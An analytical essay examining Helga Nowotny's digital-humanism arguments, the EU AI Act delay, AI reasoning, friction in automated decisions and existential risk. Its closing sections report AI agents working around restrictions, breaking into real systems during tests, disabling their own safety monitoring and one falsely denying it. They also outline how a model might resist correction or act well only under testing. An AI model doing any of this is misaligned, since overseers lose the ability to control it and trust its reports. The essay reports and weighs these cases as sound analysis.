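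This gives the lender in the earlier example sixteen more months without the new duties. Even after that, the Act won't require the random price test that would expose a self-fulfilling prediction. It does require developers to limit feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning after release, but a lender could comply without ever offering a risky borrower a cheap loan.

The delay is also hard to reconcile with precaution. A strict precautionary rule would have kept high-risk systems off the market until the standards were ready, but the EU postponed the duties and let companies keep using the systems.

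In other respects legislators made the Act stricter. After a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, they banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. They also cut the extra time companies had to start marking AI-generated content from six months to three. The EU therefore did update its rules, as the Initiative had asked in 2023, but the update loosened some rules and tightened others. Before the Commission published its proposals, 127 civil society groups and trade unions had warned in Amnesty International's *Joint statement* against a rollback of digital rights, but legislators still approved the postponement.

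### Pressure from Washington and the cost of rules

In 2023 Nowotny and Metakides treated the US as a partner, quoting in their slides a joint EU-US commitment to trustworthy AI that respects human rights and democratic values. By 2025 the US government was threatening sanctions unless the EU weakened its digital laws, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Over 40 NGOs call for a firm stance against US threats* (2025).

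The Initiative had anticipated the postponement. In an open letter in February 2025, it asked the EU to enforce the DSA and DMA fully and to press ahead with the AI Act so that all of it would apply in 2026. The Digital Humanism Initiative's *Written response to our petition by the European Commission* recounts that Prem presented the letter to the European Parliament's petitions committee that July and that every party on the committee supported it. Exactly eleven months later, Parliament voted for the postponement. In the letter, the Initiative had also endorsed reports by Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi for their proposals on investment and European integration. The Council later cited both reports as grounds for simplifying the rules.

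In September 2025 the Digital Humanism Initiative responded to Washington with *In Defense of Dignity and Independence*. The paper rejects the complaint that EU law restricts free speech and fair competition, and says that the US really objects because the laws limit the power of its digital giants. That may be the motive, but it doesn't settle whether the complaint is valid, since a law can limit a company's power and still be badly drafted. The pressure continued in April 2026, when the Commission confirmed that it planned a "dialogue" with the US on digital technologies. In EDRi's *No Privileged US Access To Europe’s Tech Law Oversight* (2026), civil society groups said they feared the dialogue would compromise enforcement. The same month EPIC (2026), an American privacy organisation, observed that US leaders were citing the EU's simplification of its own laws as evidence that they stifle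 innovation.

The Initiative calls it "demonstrably false" that regulation hinders innovation, but it does not show this in its statement, and the objection deserves a better answer. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus only gave the EU more time. Compliance costs could also protect the large companies the Act is meant to restrain, because they weigh more heavily on smaller competitors. If compliance costs €300,000, a start-up with revenue of €3 million spends 10% of it, while a company with revenue of €30 billion spends 0.001%.

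One reply is that legislators can fit duties to an organisation's size. The DMA applies only to the largest platforms, and the Omnibus simplifies some duties for smaller organisations, as Philip Haynes notes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. Ali Aslan Gümüsay and Matthias Kettemann also argue in LMU's *Regulating with Formative Power* (2026) that regulation forms the institutional basis of innovation. A hospital, for instance, may be more willing to buy a diagnostic program if someone has tested it and someone is liable for its errors. These replies show that regulation needn't slow innovation overall, though it may still slow some innovation, and sometimes it should, as with the ban on apps that undress people in photographs. The EU's missing standards are harder to defend, because they left companies preparing for duties without knowing what would satisfy them.

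### Can such systems reason?

The Initiative's 2023 statement attributes to ChatGPT a "lack of reasoning and abstraction capabilities". The slides put this more bluntly as "No reasoning". This was a respectable view at the time. According to her *Invited Lectures* page, Nowotny moderated a talk on ChatGPT by Gary Marcus, a leading critic of language models, less than three weeks before her own. But OpenAI released GPT-4 between the two talks, and in her foreword Nowotny credits it with mathematics at a level most people can only dream of. She also writes there that generative AI can't reason with abstract concepts, but adds "noch nicht" (not yet).

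The "not yet" was wise, because on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein also confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

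Each step in a proof follows from what came before, so producing one is about as clear a case of reasoning as there is. Claude can't have copied the proof, because none existed. Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The credit doesn't belong to Lean either, because it rejects bad steps but doesn't supply good ones.

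This evidence undermines the Initiative's argument, though it doesn't prove that the ChatGPT of early 2023 could reason or that Claude understands mathematics as a person does. In its statement, the Initiative inferred what the system can't do from the fact that it works by estimating which word is likely to come next. Claude is a language model too, so that fact never established the limit.

Most of the proposals do not depend on the claim. Training costs, market power, surveillance and the lack of public computing power are problems whether or not a model can reason, and they become more serious if it can, because whoever controls it then controls something more valuable. FEPS (2026), a think tank close to Europe's social democrats, published a warning about an "AI dictatorship" that would require only an alliance of very rich companies and very powerful states, not superintelligence. The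 Riemann proof shows why independent scrutiny matters. Outsiders could check it within a day because a computer can verify every step in Lean, but no comparable tool exists to check a company's promise that its model is safe.

Nowotny's ranking of dangers is more open to criticism. In the foreword she found many of the reasons for a pause in AI development sensible, though she thought a pause unrealistic. By the time of the Flemish report she was calling talk of powerful digital minds that nobody can control "an irresponsible use of hype", and she ranked such risks far below autonomous weapons, which militaries were already developing. Nowotny (2025), in *Bringing back friction*, still sees the real challenge as AI that replaces people instead of assisting them. She may be right about what deserves attention first, but she can no longer support her ranking by treating very capable AI as a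 distant prospect.

The argument for keeping people in charge also has to change. The Initiative wanted AI to act as a "side-kick" to humans. If a machine can't reason, people's greater competence is enough to justify that role. Once it reasons better than the official who signs its decisions, the justification has to be that citizens can question the official, appeal against the decision and vote out the government responsible.

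## The 2025 argument for keeping friction in an automated society

In her October 2025 essay *Bringing back friction*, Nowotny argues that human cooperation needs friction, by which she means the resistance, disagreement and delay it involves. Citizens create friction when they question an official or appeal against a decision. An AI system could remove the delay this causes, but Nowotny warns against using it that way. Her interest in the idea dates back at least to 1998, when she wrote a chapter for Nordal Åkerman's collection *The Necessity of Friction*.

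### From protein folding to public decisions

Nowotny builds her argument on the success of AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Proteins are chains of small molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and biologists need to know a protein's shape to understand what it does. Finding a single shape could take a doctoral student an entire PhD. AlphaFold2 has predicted about 200 million. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

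DeepMind put statisticians, structural biologists, computational chemists and software engineers on one team and gave them ample computing power. The team trained the program on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein shapes contributed by thousands of scientists. They also accepted a black box, which gives a protein's final shape without showing how the protein gets there. The problem was well defined because researchers can check a prediction against the shape they measure in the laboratory.

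Nowotny uses the case to introduce "artificial interdisciplinarity", in which AI combines knowledge from several fields without the people in those fields needing to understand each other. Human teams must first learn each other's vocabulary and agree on a question, a slow process that often fails. She also mentions a virtual laboratory where language models, each playing a specialist, hold "team meetings" and choose the next step with guidance from a human researcher.

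The virtual laboratory is the better example. People from different disciplines worked closely together to build AlphaFold2, and its training data came from years of slow public science. Developing the program therefore involved a great deal of friction, even though it now saves other people work. This makes Nowotny's contrast between industrial and humanistic research less clear, but it supports her main point, because a tool that speeds up research depended on slow cooperation.

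Nowotny argues that AI's success in the laboratory tempts managers and governments to seek the same efficiency elsewhere. An AI system can collect the expert knowledge on a subject, smooth out the differences and recommend something within seconds. No committee can read as much, so people easily assume that the machine knows better and treat it as a neutral arbiter. Nowotny compares it to the Leviathan, the ruler to whom people hand over their power. She considers this an old technocratic dream that is now more realistic because businesses and public institutions already use such systems to support decisions.

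She argues that it fails where people dispute the problem itself. For example, a city might want to do something about traffic in its centre. Shopkeepers complain about parking, parents about dirty air and commuters about late buses. A good model could predict how each proposal would affect all three. But someone has to specify how much a parking space is worth compared with a child's asthma, and the residents disagree about that. Using the model to set a compromise would settle their dispute without any of them agreeing to it.

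Disagreement is therefore part of the work, because it forces people to reconsider what they want to achieve together. Nowotny thinks it also releases creative energy. She relies heavily on a metaphor from physics, where nothing can move unless it has something to push off from, but this proves little about city councils. There are plainer reasons to value disagreement. Objections provide information, such as which junction floods every spring, and people accept an unwelcome decision more readily if someone has listened to them first. A city can gain both benefits without keeping AI out of the discussion. Nowotny thinks AI could help connect different groups, and complains that companies now design it mainly for speed.

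### Appeals that no person hears

The right to appeal to human judgement is one safeguard against a wrong automated decision. Nowotny points out that the more automated a system becomes, the more likely its owners are to automate the appeals too.

An automated appeal could correct a mistyped income in a loan application in seconds, faster than any clerk. But it couldn't help the borrower who pays 15% interest because of a self-fulfilling prediction, unless the lender had authorised the program to change rates.

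An appeal to a human reviewer is worth having only if the reviewer has time to think and the power to change the rule. Nowotny doesn't state this condition, but her argument depends on it. An official who must confirm 200 automated rejections in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, so the review adds delay but little judgement.

### Restraint, diversity and the 90% figure

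Nowotny wants restraints on AI that go beyond current regulation, ethical guidelines and attempts at value alignment. She wants them to prevent, contain or compensate for harms such as job losses, digital addiction, data centres' use of water and energy, and the taking of people's data without consent or payment. She doesn't describe the restraints, so at this point her proposal is more a list of harms than a programme.

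Nowotny also wants AI that augments people instead of replacing them. She follows the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argues that technology companies undervalue human talent because they measure people only against what machines do well. The distinction between augmenting and replacing people is sound but hard to turn into a rule, because a translation program that helps a nurse talk to a patient also replaces the interpreter the hospital would otherwise have called.

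Her call for diversity in research is easier to test. Nowotny fears "epistemic digital monocultures", in which everyone approaches problems the same way and gets stuck on second-best solutions. According to the NOMIS Foundation, she now co-leads a project that maps this diversity in AI research. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite several studies in which language models produced very similar research ideas, even when they came from different companies. Their own experiments suggest that part of the problem is fixable. When they gave each copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 its own topic in machine learning systems, the variety of the literature the model cited more than doubled and exceeded that of human papers.

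Finally, Nowotny returns to the universities' lack of computing power and repeats her claim that 90% of AI research funding is private. She gives no reference for this figure in the essay, and it depends on what counts as research spending. If companies spend €90 on research for every €10 of public money, the private share is 90%. Counting another €400 of company spending on data centres as research would raise it to 98%. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* attributes nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024 to industry, but that figure doesn't measure funding.

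The figure is plausible as a rough estimate, and her argument would still hold if the true share were 80%. Even if governments doubled their €10 and companies spent no more, the public share would rise only to about 18%. Universities would gain more from a large shared computer reserved for questions that companies neglect than from trying to match private spending.

### The right amount of friction

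Nowotny grants that too much friction does harm, but she does not say how to measure the right amount. She cites the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, who observed that reducing friction in computing is easy but getting the right amount for a given use is hard.

Other writers have tried to design friction into technology. Brett Frischmann, a law professor at Villanova University, discusses deliberate pauses for thought in an interview in speculativefriction's *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps*. Orlowski's *In Defence of Friction* suggests interrupting people's use of AI with moments that reveal how large and complex the system is. Both proposals would slow down someone using a screen. Nowotny is more concerned with friction between people, which a pop-up window can't create.

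A medical pilot in Utah, which is not Nowotny's example, reduces human review in stages. Since 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks only a weekly sample.

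The assurance such a schedule provides depends on how many prescriptions the physician checks. If a physician finds no serious error in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence. After 500 without a serious error, the upper limit falls to 0.6%. These limits hold only if the physician notices every serious error and later patients resemble the earlier ones. Whether 0.6% is low enough depends on the harm an error could cause. That rate may be acceptable for a cream that irritates the skin but would be far too high for a drug that can stop the heart.

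The weekly sample is a much weaker check. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong and the physician looks at 20 a week, the sample would contain no errors in about 82% of weeks. A sensible scheme would therefore tighten review again after a bad result or a software change, instead of only loosening it as the patient count rises.

For some tasks, friction can start at full review and decrease as evidence accumulates, more slowly where mistakes are worse. This works in Utah because a second expert can recognise a wrong prescription. In the dispute about city traffic, no reviewer could count the errors, because the residents don't agree on what an error would be. They need a right to reopen the decision, and that right shouldn't expire after the 500th case.

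Delay also does harm, often to people who did not cause it. When a housing benefit is late, each extra week hurts the family waiting for it but hardly affects the office processing the claim. Nowotny's case would be stronger if she distinguished friction that lets people object from friction that only makes them wait.

### Will AI replace researchers?

Nowotny writes that, despite "the hype about an 'AI scientist'", AI will not replace human researchers in the foreseeable future. She expects it to join their teams as an artificial colleague. A year later, the evidence supports her prediction for some parts of a researcher's job and contradicts it for others.

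In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether models can plan experiments as well as experts. They set eight AI research problems, each with a clear score, and recruited 24 experts, using the best attempt on each problem as the human standard. The experts and models only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI program did the coding for everyone. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, so it could reach in about 17 hours a score that took them 40. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the low end is above the human standard. An average run cost $282 with the model and $9,123 with an expert.

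The researchers chose the problems themselves, so TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can find a problem worth solving. When they hid the scoring method from two older models, efficiency fell by about half, but this test covered four tasks, so the drop could be chance. They also labelled 540 of the models' submissions and found no truly new components, but the human submissions had none either, which weakens this result as evidence against AI.

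Choosing what to work on still looks harder for AI. Zhong and colleagues gave six language models the literature up to the end of 2025 and compared their proposals with papers published in 2026. The proposals' agreement with those papers' ideas was only 18% of the human level. Such agreement isn't a direct measure of quality, but in a blind review, experts also gave the lowest ratings to proposals that no human paper resembled. Most of the models were small and cheap, however, so the result is weak evidence about the best ones. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested frontier models, which proposed many worthwhile experiments, but it found no clear evidence that the proposal a model picked as its best was better than the first one it wrote down.

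Experts don't fully agree on which research topics to choose. Anthropic built a test of research judgement from 92 pairs of proposals. It looked for cases where people agree, but still estimated that researchers would agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time. This supports Nowotny's case for diversity, since a single model choosing everyone's topics would suppress reasonable disagreement.

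Her forecast therefore holds for now if it means that people still have to choose the problems, but it no longer holds for planning experiments on a well-defined problem, where the best model is already cheaper and more efficient than strong experts. By Jaffe and Sherburn's measure, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

### Existential risk as a "willful distraction"

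Some AI companies warn that their future models could wipe out humanity but continue to build them. Nowotny calls these warnings "a willful distraction" from present harms. She thinks AI is unlikely to wipe anyone out, while humans continue to kill each other. In *KI-Forscherin Theresa Züger*, an interview by Bergt (2026), the AI researcher Züger likewise says that technology bosses who talk about the end of humanity want to shift responsibility.

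They may well be right about some of the bosses. But a bad motive doesn't make a warning false, and many people who give this one have no model to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, whose 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics Nowotny mentions in the same essay, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

People can have good reason to take the risk seriously without trusting companies. Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour that looks right to them, so it may learn a different goal from the one they intended. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this the central problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computers and access, and hard to reach once someone has switched the system off. A capable system could therefore have a reason to resist correction even if nobody designed it to preserve itself. If it can distinguish a test from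 real use, it might behave well only in the test. Competition pushes companies to release models before anyone can rule this out, and if a system is more capable than its overseers, they might be unable to correct it later.

A sceptic can dispute any step in this argument, especially the one from resisting correction to overpowering humanity, but Nowotny accepts several of the others. She writes that AI manipulates and deceives, that nobody fully understands how neural networks reach their results, and that it is unclear who will be in control if companies build an AI equal to humans at everything. She replies that AI "cannot exist without us". That is true today, but people increasingly depend on AI too, which makes it harder to switch off.

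The incidents of 2026 bear on the earlier links. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake connected them to the real internet. Much of the fault was therefore human, which makes the cases poor evidence of bad intent. They are better evidence of weak oversight, because Anthropic's first search missed a break-in from January, which the company found only in August while preparing records for outside evaluators.

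Other cases are harder to blame on a mistaken setup. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) covers two later cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

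These cases show that AI agents sometimes get around the limits people set for them, and that their makers can't always say why. None of the cases shows an AI pursuing a plan against people.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of the evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was light and relied on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing.

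This supports Nowotny's view of the present but undermines her view of the future, because if limited ability keeps the risk low, that reassurance will no longer hold as ability grows. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, found that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but that they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Citizens can't debate a danger if a company may withhold the evidence about it, a complaint that Nowotny and the people she dismisses could share.

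Their remedies overlap as well. According to JETZT's *Vergiss deinen Arbeitsplatz, angeblich gefährdet KI die Menschheit* (2026), Austria and other states want independent experts to test new models before release, governments to tell each other about serious incidents, and an international body to carry out inspections. A regulator could use the same tests to look for discrimination and for attempts to evade oversight, so addressing one danger needn't mean neglecting the other.

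The two concerns are also closer than Nowotny allows. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control to AI that is far below superhuman level, even if no machine seizes power. A city whose residents can no longer reopen an automated decision would have lost some control. Nowotny's essay is largely about that danger, so she could take loss of control seriously without changing her main argument.

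### Competent rebels

Nowotny's memoir, *Zukunft braucht Weisheit* ("The future needs wisdom"), appeared in German in January 2026. In the foreword, she insists that the book is an account of her experience with the sciences and of the borders she crossed between disciplines, countries and institutions, not an autobiography. She hopes that more young people will become "competent rebels", who question existing arrangements and learn enough to change them. She writes that rebels without scientific competence don't get far under political pressure, and that people who have only competence can become irrelevant or end up serving others' purposes.

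She put it more practically in the Complexity Science Hub's February 2026 interview *Wisdom is what our future needs*, where she said that a competent rebel has solid evidence, knows the rules of the game and plays by them without cynicism. This describes the person who provides useful friction, which the friction essay does not do. Someone who can show that a lender's score causes the defaults it predicts is harder to ignore than someone who simply distrusts algorithms. But competence takes years and money, so a society that relied on it alone would hear mostly from the well educated.

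Helga Nowotny's website lists an interview about the memoir, published in the German weekly *Die Zeit* under a headline that translates as "It is important not to wait until one knows everything clearly and for certain". Valuing deliberation, as her essay does, therefore need not mean waiting for all the facts before acting. The same principle counts against waiting for proof that AI endangers humanity.

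The friction essay calls for a "humanistic culture" of AI and doesn't use the term digital humanism, but Nowotny still supported the movement. In an endorsement of Hannes Werthner's 2025 book *Digital Humanism*, dated 4 December 2025 and quoted by the bookseller Schweitzer, she writes that "Digital Humanism is the road to be pursued" and that people can't offload responsibility to machines. The endorsement alone is weak evidence of her support, because cover endorsements are always favorable and Werthner is an old ally. But Nowotny also moderated one of the movement's online lectures, on openness in AI, on 24 February 2026, according to her list of invited lectures.
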